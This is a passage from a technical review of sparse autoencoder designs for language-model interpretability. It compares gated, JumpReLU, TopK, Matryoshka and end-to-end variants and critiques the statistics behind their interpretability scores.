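The bracket is 1 where g is positive and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The loss is

‖x − x̂(h)‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖²

The penalty still shrinks g, but the reconstruction x̂(h) uses only the sign of g and takes the feature strengths from the other path. The yes-or-no gate provides no gradient, so the third term trains it by making ReLU(g) reconstruct the activation too. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't distort the real decoder.

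Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated autoencoder's advantage in reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took trained ReLU autoencoders, froze their directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but reconstruction was still much worse than with gated autoencoders. Gated training therefore seems to find better directions too, and the resulting latents could in principle be easier or harder to describe than those of a ReLU autoencoder.

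### Why a gated encoder with tied weights is a JumpReLU encoder

Two full encoder matrices would be expensive, so the gated design makes each row of W_mag a positive multiple of the corresponding row of W_gate. For a single latent, write w_mag = ρ w_gate with ρ > 0, and let z = w_mag·x + b_mag be the strength before the ReLU. Then

w_gate·x = (z − b_mag)/ρ

and the gate opens when

(z − b_mag)/ρ + b_gate > 0, that is, when z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

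If θ is the right-hand side, then h = 1[z > θ] ReLU(z). This is the JumpReLU formula when θ is positive. When θ is zero or negative, the gate has no effect and the formula reduces to an ordinary ReLU. For example, θ is 2 when ρ = 1.5, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = 0.5. An activation with w_gate·x = 2 then has an open gate and a strength of 3.5. If w_gate·x is 0.9 instead, the gate is closed because z is 1.85, which is below the threshold.

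A trained gated autoencoder and a trained JumpReLU autoencoder can compute the same function, so comparing them mostly compares their training methods. TopK is similar, but its threshold varies by token. Similar scores among these three designs would be less surprising than similar scores between any of them and the plain ReLU autoencoder.

### Gated against ReLU autoencoders in April 2024

The gated paper did make the comparison with ReLU autoencoders, using human raters. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma 7B. The latents came from dictionaries for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at several layers. Raters saw them in random order without knowing the design, tried to explain each one, mainly from its strongest activations, and marked it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable. (For attention outputs in Gemma,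 which they rated separately because of a software problem, they did know the site.)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored the answers as 2, 1 and 0 and paired each gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same model, site, layer and rater. This gave 171 pairs.

| Site | Mean difference, gated minus ReLU | 90% confidence interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
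| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

They concluded that gated latents were at least comparable, but could not say they were better. The overall 90 percent interval, from 0 to 0.26, fits that conclusion because it leaves little room for gated latents to be worse but plenty for them to be somewhat better.

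On MLP outputs, the gated advantage was a fifth of the full scale and would remain statistically significant after correcting for the three sites tested. But the result comes from only 57 pairs, and the researchers also broke the results down by layer and by rater, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The ReLU autoencoders also had 50 percent more latents than the gated ones, to compensate for gated training steps taking up to 50 percent more compute. Raters judged latents mainly by the examples that activated them most strongly, so the comparison put little weight on weak activations, where a threshold should help most.

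### The study on Gemma 2 9B

The JumpReLU paper compared gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders but did not include the plain ReLU design. All dictionaries had the same width, about 131,000 latents, and were trained on 8 billion tokens. The comparison covered MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design and matched or slightly outperformed TopK.

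For the human ratings, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked three autoencoders of each design at each site and layer, those with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. This gave 81 autoencoders, 27 per design. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, blind and in random order, for a total of 405 ratings, 135 per design. This time raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. They answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single thing.

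The three designs had similar shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no" answers. The paper plots these shares with 95 percent intervals but does not report a test of the differences between designs.

The automated part was much larger, covering 154 autoencoders at five or six levels of sparsity, with 1,000 latents from each. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, wrote a description of each latent and then simulated its activations token by token. The mean correlation between simulated and real activations rose slightly from gated to JumpReLU, and apparently again from JumpReLU to TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the improvement small but notable, and point out that the correlation varied far more between latents of the same design than the mean did between designs.

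The small gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Gemini Flash simulated activations, without seeing the real values, on the same passages it had used to write the description. A description could therefore score well even if it failed on new text. Second, the means combine dictionaries with very different L0. Sparser dictionaries often score higher, so a slightly different mix of sparsity levels could produce a small gap between designs.

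### What gap the studies could have detected

The raters' verdict of "similar" is most informative if the ratings would probably have revealed a real difference. The April study allows a rough estimate of that probability. Its interval of ±0.13 around the mean implies a standard error of about 0.08. With 171 pairs, that implies an SD of about 1.03 for the difference within a pair.

The July ratings can also be paired, since every rater judged one latent from each autoencoder design at every combination of site, layer and sparsity. If those ratings varied as much as the April ones, the standard error with 135 pairs is 1.03/√135, or 0.09. An observed difference must then reach 0.17 to be significant at the 95 percent level. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.25. On the scale from 0 to 2, that is equivalent to one latent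 in four moving up a step, for instance from "maybe" to "yes".

If about half of one design's latents got a "yes", another design's share would need to be about 17 percentage points higher for the same 80 percent chance of a significant result. A true difference of 0.13, the April estimate for gated over ReLU, would have come out as significant in less than a third of such studies. Detecting it reliably takes about 500 pairs, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes more than 3,000.

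With these sample sizes, a large difference between the designs is unlikely, but "equally interpretable" is a stronger claim. To support it, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With 135 latents per design, the human study is about as imprecise as an automated comparison of 128 latents per dictionary, for which the threshold was 0.03 to 0.04. It could easily have missed a difference like the 0.019 that Chanin measured between two dictionaries of different widths.

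The automated study, by contrast, used about 51,000 latents per design. If the correlations of individual latents had an SD of 0.25, sampling would give each design's mean a standard error of only about 0.001. Even a small gap between the means would then be unlikely to come from the choice of latents. It could still come from differences in sparsity or from chance variation between training runs, and sampling more latents would not reduce either effect.

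Random samples are also too small to show a difference that the JumpReLU paper found by other means. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than gated ones did, and these high-frequency latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06 percent of any dictionary, or fewer than 79 latents out of 131,000. A random sample of 135 latents would contain at most about 0.08 of them on average, and a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one. But they fire so often that, in a dictionary with 79 of them and an L0 of 100, they would account for at least about 8 percent of all firings.

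### Anthropic's tests and what came after

The DeepMind researchers say their human ratings are consistent with an earlier comparison of TopK and gated autoencoders by Cunningham and Conerly at Anthropic in June 2024. In August, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a further, preliminary comparison of six autoencoder variants, prompted by the new designs that address shrinkage. To keep other settings the same, the team applied the main change of each design to its own training set-up, with about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized model.

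Its tests use examples of text that activates a latent, without the written description. In the "sort" test, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, receives the strongest examples for two latents and picks the latent that another passage is more likely to activate. In the "contrastive" test, it receives examples for one latent and two nearly identical sentences, only one of which contains a certain concept, such as sarcasm or the number 7. It then picks the sentence that activates the latent. Random guessing scores 50 percent on both tests.

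The newer variants did better than the standard ReLU autoencoder but scored close to one another. Anthropic judged that the tests were probably not precise enough to distinguish them, and suggested choosing by ease of use or by how well a design scales.

Sparsity may partly explain the advantage over the ReLU autoencoder. Anthropic compared variants at equal reconstruction error, where the newer ones need fewer active latents, whereas the DeepMind raters compared dictionaries with similar L0. Anthropic had also chosen its tests because their results tracked the training loss on ordinary autoencoders, so a variant with a better loss was likely to do well on them.

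Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind then released more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, all of them JumpReLU. Interpretability played little part in this choice. They said they chose JumpReLU because it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and let the number of active latents vary from token to token. They also noted that researchers did not agree on any reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

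Later work broadly agrees that these three designs score similarly, and SAEBench has since evaluated all three and four others with one procedure. The 2026 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 also suggests that JumpReLU and TopK score similarly, since they had similar shares of the recurring latents that tend to score well.

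## Matryoshka and six other autoencoders in SAEBench

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs (ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka) and ran the same tests on all of them. Most of the designs aim for better reconstruction at a given L0. The Matryoshka design instead gives up a little reconstruction to reduce a fault called feature absorption. It reduces absorption a great deal, so it is a useful test of whether interpretability scores respond to a real change in the latents.

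### BatchTopK and p-annealing

BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of B tokens instead of to each token. With z again standing for the entries before any cut-off,

h_i = z_i if z_i ≥ τ, otherwise 0

where τ is the (B × k)-th largest entry in the batch. For example, take k = 2 and two tokens with the entries (5, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The four largest entries are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so three latents fire on the first token and one on the second. TopK would have dropped the 3 and kept the 0.5.

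After training, a fixed threshold replaces τ so that a latent's firing does not depend on which other texts are in the batch. The finished dictionary is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. Even a TopK autoencoder changes little when switched to such a threshold after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the switch reduced the share of variance explained only from 0.858 to 0.851.

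P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the sparsity penalty to

λ Σ h_i^p

with an exponent p that starts at 1 and falls during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every positive term approaches 1, and the sum approaches the number of active latents. For two latents with strengths 4 and 0.25, the sum is 4.25 at p = 1, 2.5 at p = 0.5 and 2.08 at p = 0.2. A lower p also reduces shrinkage. At p = 0.5, the penalty pulls the stronger latent down with only a quarter of the force it has at p = 1, for the same λ. Starting at a low p would be risky, because the pull on very weak latents is then so strong that it can switch them off before they have learned anything.

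### Feature absorption

Absorption happens when a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily", which has its own latent.

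Training for sparsity rewards dictionaries in which a general latent stays off when a more specific one fires. Let g be the direction for female words and s an extra direction for "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is g on an ordinary female word and g + s on "Lily". A dictionary with latents for g and s can reconstruct both activations exactly, and so can one with latents for g and g + s. The first needs two active latents on "Lily", but the second needs only one, provided that its g latent doesn't fire there, so the second is sparser. If the number of active latents, k, is fixed, the second dictionary can use the spare one to represent something else about the token and lower the error.

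Wider dictionaries have more room for specific latents, so absorption tends to get worse with width. In SAEBench, absorption increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

### The nested loss

A Matryoshka autoencoder has an ordered list of latents. Training requires several nested prefixes of that list, each containing the one before, to reconstruct the activation on their own:

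loss = Σ_{m ∈ M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

x̂_m = b_D + Σ_{i ≤ m} h_i d_i

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, and L_aux is the usual term for reviving dead latents. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used prefix lengths M = {2048, 6144, 14336, 30720, 65536} and selected the active latents with BatchTopK. With a single prefix of length 65536, the loss is the same as that of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder.

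Suppose the general latent, for female words, is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" is in the last group. Of these two latents, the first four prefixes then contain only the general one. If it does not fire on "Lily", each of these prefixes has an error of ‖g + s‖² = 2. If it fires with a strength of 1, the error is ‖s‖² = 1. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss on every "Lily" token, and it reduces the total loss only if the latent it frees lowers the other errors by more than 4.

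This protection works only between groups. Two latents in the same group belong to the same prefixes, so the nested loss adds no pressure to keep the general one active. More than half of the latents in the main experiment are in the last group. The number of groups should therefore affect absorption. In shorter training runs, absorption was worse with three groups than with five, and slightly better with ten than with five.

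Small prefixes can also cause hedging, where a prefix with too few latents for all the features tends to mix features that occur together. For example, if "Lily" accounts for many of the female words, the general latent reconstructs the activation better on its own when its direction tilts from g towards s. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post that accompanies a set of trained dictionaries, hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions in toy models. Letting the errors of later groups adjust the earlier latents therefore moderates the hedging. When Bussmann and colleagues prevented this adjustment, absorption decreased at low L0, but the reconstructions preserved less of the model's prediction ability and single latents were worse at detecting labelled concepts.

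*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents recur in another training run or at another sparsity.

### What the seven designs scored

Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEBench autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained each design at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and at six target levels of L0 from 20 to 640, using the same text in the same order. Designs that control sparsity through a penalty can only roughly hit a target L0, and the L0 values in the results run from 20 to 1,000, so comparing designs at matched L0 means comparing their whole curves across L0 values.

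In the reconstruction results for the largest width on Gemma, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the designs were about equal, but p-annealing and ReLU were still behind.

Karvonen and colleagues plot interpretability scores for every design but don't name a winner. They report that Matryoshka did best or nearly best on five of SAEBench's eight tests, and that ReLU lost to the other designs on five, but neither group of five includes interpretability. They also say that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's tests in general.

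Bussmann and colleagues used the same scoring procedure and reached a slightly more favourable conclusion. They describe Matryoshka latents as more interpretable than those of many other designs, but comparable to those of BatchTopK, the natural control for the nested loss.

On other measures, the same two designs are far apart. These are the results at an L0 of 40 and a width of 65,536:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
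|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |

The absorption test uses the first letters of tokens. For each letter, researchers train a linear probe on the activations to recognise tokens that start with it, and then find the latent that does this best. They add further latents to this main set if detection improves noticeably. On some tokens, the probe is right but the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains. If M is what the main latents supply and A is what other latents supply, SAEBench gives such a token an absorption score of

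A / (A + M)

For example, the score is 0.75 when M = 1 and A = 3. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting tokens that show no absorption as zero.

The gap between 0.49 and 0.05 is very large. Karvonen and colleagues also found that hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and on one test of removing unwanted concepts. However, the absorption test covers only spelling, and its noise is unknown because Chanin left it out of the reseed measurements.

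Training details can also reverse a ranking on this test. In December 2024, an earlier version of SAEBench showed less absorption in ReLU autoencoders than in other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training recipe, ReLU autoencoders showed the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which makes a dictionary effectively narrower. Narrower dictionaries show less absorption.

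### Why the interpretability score barely reflects absorption

A general latent that omits a few cases is still easy to describe. Suppose the explainer writes "female words and names" for the latent that doesn't fire on "Lily". SAEBench tests this description on four activating passages and ten random ones. The omission lowers accuracy only if a random passage contains "Lily" and the scorer wrongly predicts that the latent fires. If one passage in 1,000 contains the name, this happens in about 1 percent of tests and makes one of the 14 answers wrong, so the latent's expected score falls by about 0.0007. The latent for "Lily" is also extremely easy to describe.

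Sampling latents makes any improvement even harder to detect. The general latents that nesting protects are mostly in the early groups, and a random sample of 1,000 of the 65,536 latents contains about 31 of the first 2,048. Even if nesting raised the score of each of those 31 by 0.1, the mean would rise by only 0.003, about a fifth of the 0.016 difference needed to distinguish two single scores.

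Matryoshka's general latents could therefore score much better even when the mean scores tie. A more direct test would score 1,000 latents from the first group alone and compare them with latents from a BatchTopK autoencoder of that group's width and L0. Bussmann and colleagues trained matching BatchTopK autoencoders for every prefix of one Matryoshka dictionary, but used them to compare reconstruction and the overlap between latents. They measured overlap by training a second, smaller dictionary on each dictionary's decoder directions. At the largest width, the smaller dictionary explained 55 percent of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42 percent in the Matryoshka directions, so Matryoshka latents share less with each other.

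Nesting can also lower the interpretability score. The variant with ten groups scored considerably worse than the standard one with five, although it had slightly less absorption. Bussmann and colleagues don't explain the lower score, but hedging is one possible cause, since the first of the ten groups has only 384 latents.

### Nesting by strength

In May 2025, Balagansky and colleagues proposed HierarchicalTopK, which also trains several reconstructions at once but ranks the latents afresh on every token. The first reconstruction uses only the strongest latent, the next uses the two strongest, and so on:

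loss = (1/K) Σ_{j=1}^{K} ‖x − x̂_j‖²

where x̂_j uses the j strongest latents on that token. The order in a Matryoshka dictionary is fixed, so a latent in the last group can never help a smaller prefix. In HierarchicalTopK, any latent can come first on a token where it is strong enough. The purpose is also different. One dictionary trained with K = 128 can run at any L0 up to 128, so researchers need not train a new one for each level. Computing the loss at every eighth value of j worked as well as computing it at all of them.

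Balagansky and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench's procedure. The HierarchicalTopK dictionary had almost the same interpretability score at an L0 of 128 as at 32. They trained separate TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with k = 32 and k = 128, and those with k = 128 tended to score lower.

If this holds up, the gap between designs depends on the L0 at which researchers measure it. HierarchicalTopK would look clearly better at an L0 of 128 and about the same at 32. The usual drop in scores at higher L0 would also be partly caused by the training loss. Balagansky and colleagues observed that HierarchicalTopK latents fire less often and more strongly, which is one possible reason.

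The comparison is not quite even, because the two HierarchicalTopK scores come from one dictionary and the baseline scores come from dictionaries trained separately. Using the same latent directions at both settings favours similar scores. A TopK dictionary trained with k = 128 and scored at both settings would have been a closer control.

### BatchTopK and Matryoshka followed through training

These comparisons rely mainly on finished dictionaries. Chanin scored dictionaries repeatedly during training to see whether the differences between them are stable. One set contained a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka autoencoder at each of k = 50 and k = 100. All four had 32,768 latents and took activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as input. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench, and saved 28 checkpoints of each.

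The interpretability score rose during training for all four dictionaries. Chanin measured how well the score separates them by dividing the standard deviation of their four average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, after removing each dictionary's overall trend. The ratio was 1.8 for interpretability and 14.2 for squared reconstruction error. It was between 5.4 and 6.6 for a set of probing tests, which measure how well a few latents detect labelled concepts.

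Choosing a winner from one checkpoint seems more reliable for interpretability than Chanin concludes. Chanin describes it as roughly a coin flip for tests with ratios this low. If the true differences and the fluctuations are both normally distributed, a ratio of 1.8 means that one checkpoint ranks a pair of dictionaries correctly about 84 percent of the time. Picking the best of four is harder, but still far better than guessing.

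The ratio is weaker evidence about the designs than it appears, because the four dictionaries differ in k as well as in the loss. Part of the spread, perhaps most of it, may come from the difference between a k of 50 and a k of 100. Some could also come from the training seed, because Chanin trained each dictionary only once.

### Four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each

Chanin's second experiment did repeat the training, with three seeds for each of four variants of the Matryoshka loss. The variants used one, two, three and four randomly drawn prefix lengths, respectively, at each training step, in addition to the full width. All 12 dictionaries had k = 100 and were trained on 300 million tokens.

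Chanin divided the variance in each of 34 SAEBench scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. If scores were pure noise, the variant's share would exceed 0.10 about 2 percent of the time, and 0.20 less than 0.1 percent of the time. Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for reliable evidence. Only seven scores passed it: four measures related to reconstruction, two probing scores and one test of whether a single fact can be changed without affecting others.

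The interpretability score did not meet the threshold. The variant accounted for 0.16 of its variance, the seed for 0.11, and the checkpoint for 0.72. The checkpoint share overstates the noise because it includes ordinary improvement during training.

A share of 0.16 is still weak evidence that the variants differ. With three seeds per variant, seed differences alone would produce a variant share of about a third of 0.11, or 0.04. The observed share is 4.4 times as large, just above the ratio of 4.07 needed for significance at the 5 percent level in a standard F test with this number of runs. But this is one of 34 scores, and the published shares are rounded, so the exact ratio could be below 4.07.

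The variants ranked in the same order by reconstruction error with all three seeds, from lowest with one random prefix to highest with four. For interpretability, the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.67, as high as for the best probing scores. But one seed produced a different top variant from the other two, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have recommended the wrong one.

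### A ranking without a language model as judge

The explainer and scorer add noise, which is one reason to look for a measure that needs neither. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses pairs of stories that describe the same subject in opposite ways. For "computer", one story is about a machine with enormous speed and memory, and the other is about an inert device that cannot add two numbers. GPT-4.1 wrote all 5,000 pairs, which cover 1,000 subjects.

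For each pair, CE-Bench averages every latent's activation over each story, which gives two vectors, V₁ and V₂. It then calculates

contrast = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence = max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

where the maximum is over latents. A high contrast means that some latent responds to the difference between the stories. A high independence means that some latent responds to this subject much more or less than to the average subject. The final score is contrast plus independence minus 0.25 times a sparsity term, which lowers the score of dictionaries with more active latents.

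Gulko and colleagues applied this to 36 SAEBench autoencoders of six designs, all with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. TopK and p-annealing scored highest. The researchers left out Matryoshka because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores for that design to compare their results with.

CE-Bench reports that its high rankings of TopK and p-annealing match SAEBench's own interpretability scores. Across the 48 dictionaries used to check agreement, the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.71 and put 77 percent of pairs in the same order. That is fairly good agreement overall, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks agree about designs, because the dictionaries also differ in sparsity and width. Scores on both benchmarks tend to be higher for sparser and wider dictionaries, so the two could agree on those effects and still order the designs differently at a fixed L0.

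This is a real concern because, without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55 and 70 percent of pairs were in the same order. Gulko and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, so the 0.71 is not an independent check. A useful test would compare the two rankings of the six designs separately at each level of L0.

CE-Bench also differs from a mean interpretability score because it takes a maximum over latents. Each part of the score for a story pair therefore depends on only one highly responsive latent out of about 65,000. Replacing the maximum with an average lowered the rank correlation with SAEBench to 0.58.

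The scale of the score is unclear too. Gulko and colleagues describe rescaling the differences to between 0 and 1 before taking the maximum, which would make every maximum equal to 1, yet their worked example has scores of 109.3 and 195.9. If the published scores were not rescaled, designs with stronger activations could rank higher for that reason alone. TopK would benefit because it has no penalty that shrinks its activations.

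Even a close match between the two rankings would be limited evidence about the designs. CE-Bench scored dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues had already trained for SAEBench, and Bussmann and colleagues took their baselines from the same collection. If a TopK or p-annealing training run happened to turn out unusually well there, that chance advantage would carry into all three comparisons.

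## Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output

All the designs compared so far learn to reproduce an activation, and squared error weights every direction of the activation equally. But Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that equal-sized changes to the activation could differ by up to a factor of 1,000 in their effect on the language model's predictions, depending on their direction. A dictionary may therefore use latents for patterns that hardly affect the output.

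Suppose an activation is 3u + v, where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles, and only v affects the output. If just one latent can fire, a dictionary trained on squared error represents u, because omitting u costs 9 and omitting v costs 1. A dictionary trained on the output represents v. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed this second kind of training. (Transcoders change the target in a different way.)

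### Three losses

End-to-end training replaces the activation x at layer l with the reconstruction x̂ and runs the rest of the model on it. The model's own weights stay frozen, and only the dictionary learns. The loss compares the model's original probabilities for the next token, y, with the altered ones, ŷ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum is over all tokens t that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the replacement changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, KL(ŷ, y) is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37. Reversing the order gives a different value, KL(y, ŷ) = 0.51.

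Braun and colleagues compared three losses. Apart from constant factors, they are:

local = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

end-to-end = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖h‖₁

end-to-end + downstream = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖h‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ_{k=l+1}^{L−1} ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The local loss is the same as the basic ReLU autoencoder's. In the third loss, L is the number of layers, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at a later layer k, and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at that layer after the replacement. These downstream terms are meant to keep the model from producing the same output through different computations. With KL divergence alone, a latent could affect the output through a step in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else.

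The downstream terms also partly restore the old objective of reconstructing activations. Later blocks add to the residual stream, so a component missing at layer l usually stays missing in later layers, and the third loss penalises its absence even if it has no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may encourage the autoencoder to learn less important latents.

Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local one, but at the same L0 they raised the model's prediction loss by less than 45 percent as much as it did.

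### How the change could affect scores

Scores could rise because the dictionary no longer has to represent patterns that the model ignores, some of which are probably hard to describe. Braun and colleagues found a possible example at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, in a cluster that contained 593 latents from the local dictionary but only two from the downstream one. Some of the latents made sense individually, but the cluster had no common theme. Its latents were all related to one direction in the activations, which the downstream dictionary reconstructed poorly at most positions. But the 593 local latents made up only about 2 percent of the local dictionary's live latents, or about four in a sample of 200, so they can have little effect on the mean score.

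End-to-end dictionaries also seem to split features less. At layer 6, the local dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", whereas the downstream dictionary had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. This could raise or lower interpretability scores, since a latent for "by" and a latent for "by" after a verb of killing are both easy to describe.

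Training on KL divergence could lower scores because very different dictionaries can satisfy it. Each block rescales the residual stream before using it, so a reconstruction can be much shorter than the original activation and still produce nearly the same output. At layer 10, reconstructions averaged 15 percent of the original activations' length for the purely end-to-end dictionary, 32 percent for the downstream version and 91 percent for the local one. The purely end-to-end latents also differed greatly between two training seeds, while those of the other two versions were similar across seeds. Many sets of latents can evidently preserve the output, and the loss does not favour sets that are easy to describe.

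Shi and colleagues point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that can be described well in words. Equal interpretability scores would therefore still be a good result for end-to-end training if its latents matter more to the output.

### Scores on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues compared interpretability scores for the downstream and local versions on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10. They scored about 200 latents from each dictionary but did not score the purely end-to-end version, where the risk of strange latents is greatest. GPT-4 Turbo described each latent from the five examples that activated it most strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the description to simulate the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating examples.

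They compared two pairs of dictionaries at each layer, one with similar L0 and one with similar increases in prediction loss. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the local dictionary first, and a positive difference means the downstream version scored higher.

| Layer | Matched on | L0 | Live latents | Score difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18 / 18 | 18,000 / 15,000 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 0.61 |
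| 6 | L0 | 43 / 37 | 21,000 / 15,000 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 10 | L0 | 75 / 70 | 28,000 / 25,000 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Prediction loss | 74 / 36 | 41,000 / 18,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 6 | Prediction loss | 69 / 37 | 26,000 / 15,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | Prediction loss | 163 / 70 | 33,000 / 25,000 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.41 |

At similar prediction loss, the downstream version scored higher at layers 2 and 6, and there was no significant difference at layer 10. The differences at layers 2 and 6 remain significant after correction for six tests. At similar L0, no layer showed a significant difference. The average difference across the three L0-matched pairs is close to zero, with an interval of about ±0.03, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. However, the intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of latents,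 and each comparison uses one training run per training loss.

The test also penalised overly broad descriptions too little, because it used only passages that strongly activate the latent. Harder contrast passages would probably lower the scores of finely split latents most, which might favour the downstream version.

### Sparsity or the objective

All the dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, but the pairs with similar prediction loss differed in L0 and in the number of live latents. The local dictionaries had about twice the L0 of their counterparts and, at layer 2, more than twice as many live latents.

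At layer 6, sparsity can account for the whole gap. Both comparisons there use the same downstream dictionary, but the local dictionaries differ in sparsity. The downstream dictionary scored 0.01 below the local one with an L0 of 43 and 0.10 above the local one with an L0 of 69, so the sparser local dictionary must have scored about 0.11 higher than the other. Both local dictionaries were trained on squared error, so the objective can't explain that difference. Balagansky and colleagues also found lower scores for less sparse TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders.

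At layer 10, however, the two local dictionaries' scores differed by only about 0.01, even though their L0 values were 75 and 163. Sparsity evidently doesn't affect scores equally at every layer. Layer 10 is also a weaker test of the downstream terms, because Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 there and to 2.5 at the other two layers.

The number of live latents is less likely to explain the higher scores. Wider dictionaries generally scored better in SAEBench. If having more live latents has the same effect, the downstream version was at a disadvantage in every pair because it had fewer of them.

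Training autoencoders to preserve the model's output made no detectable difference to interpretability scores at a given sparsity. Its advantage at layers 2 and 6 is probably indirect, because it preserves the model's predictions with fewer active latents, and the sparser dictionaries scored higher. This advantage still matters to someone who needs a dictionary with a certain prediction loss.

### Later comparisons of KL training

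Olmo and colleagues compared end-to-end TopK autoencoders with ordinary ones and with their own design, which uses gradients to choose the active latents, at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of GPT-2 small. All had an L0 of 32 and about 15,000 latents. Three raters, who didn't know which design each latent came from, judged whether it responded to a single thing.

The end-to-end latents were slightly less interpretable than the other two kinds. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the comparison used about 128 latents per design and the paper reports no significance test. The paper also found that 29 percent of end-to-end latents were dead at an L0 of 32, compared with 43 percent of ordinary TopK latents.

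Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report automated scores for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. As baselines for a different method, they trained ordinary TopK autoencoders and two versions trained only on a KL loss. For one version, the loss compared next-token probabilities at the 16 positions where the reconstruction replaced the activation. For the other, it compared them at the 16 positions after those. Each score is the mean simulation score of 400 latents on examples the explainer had not seen.

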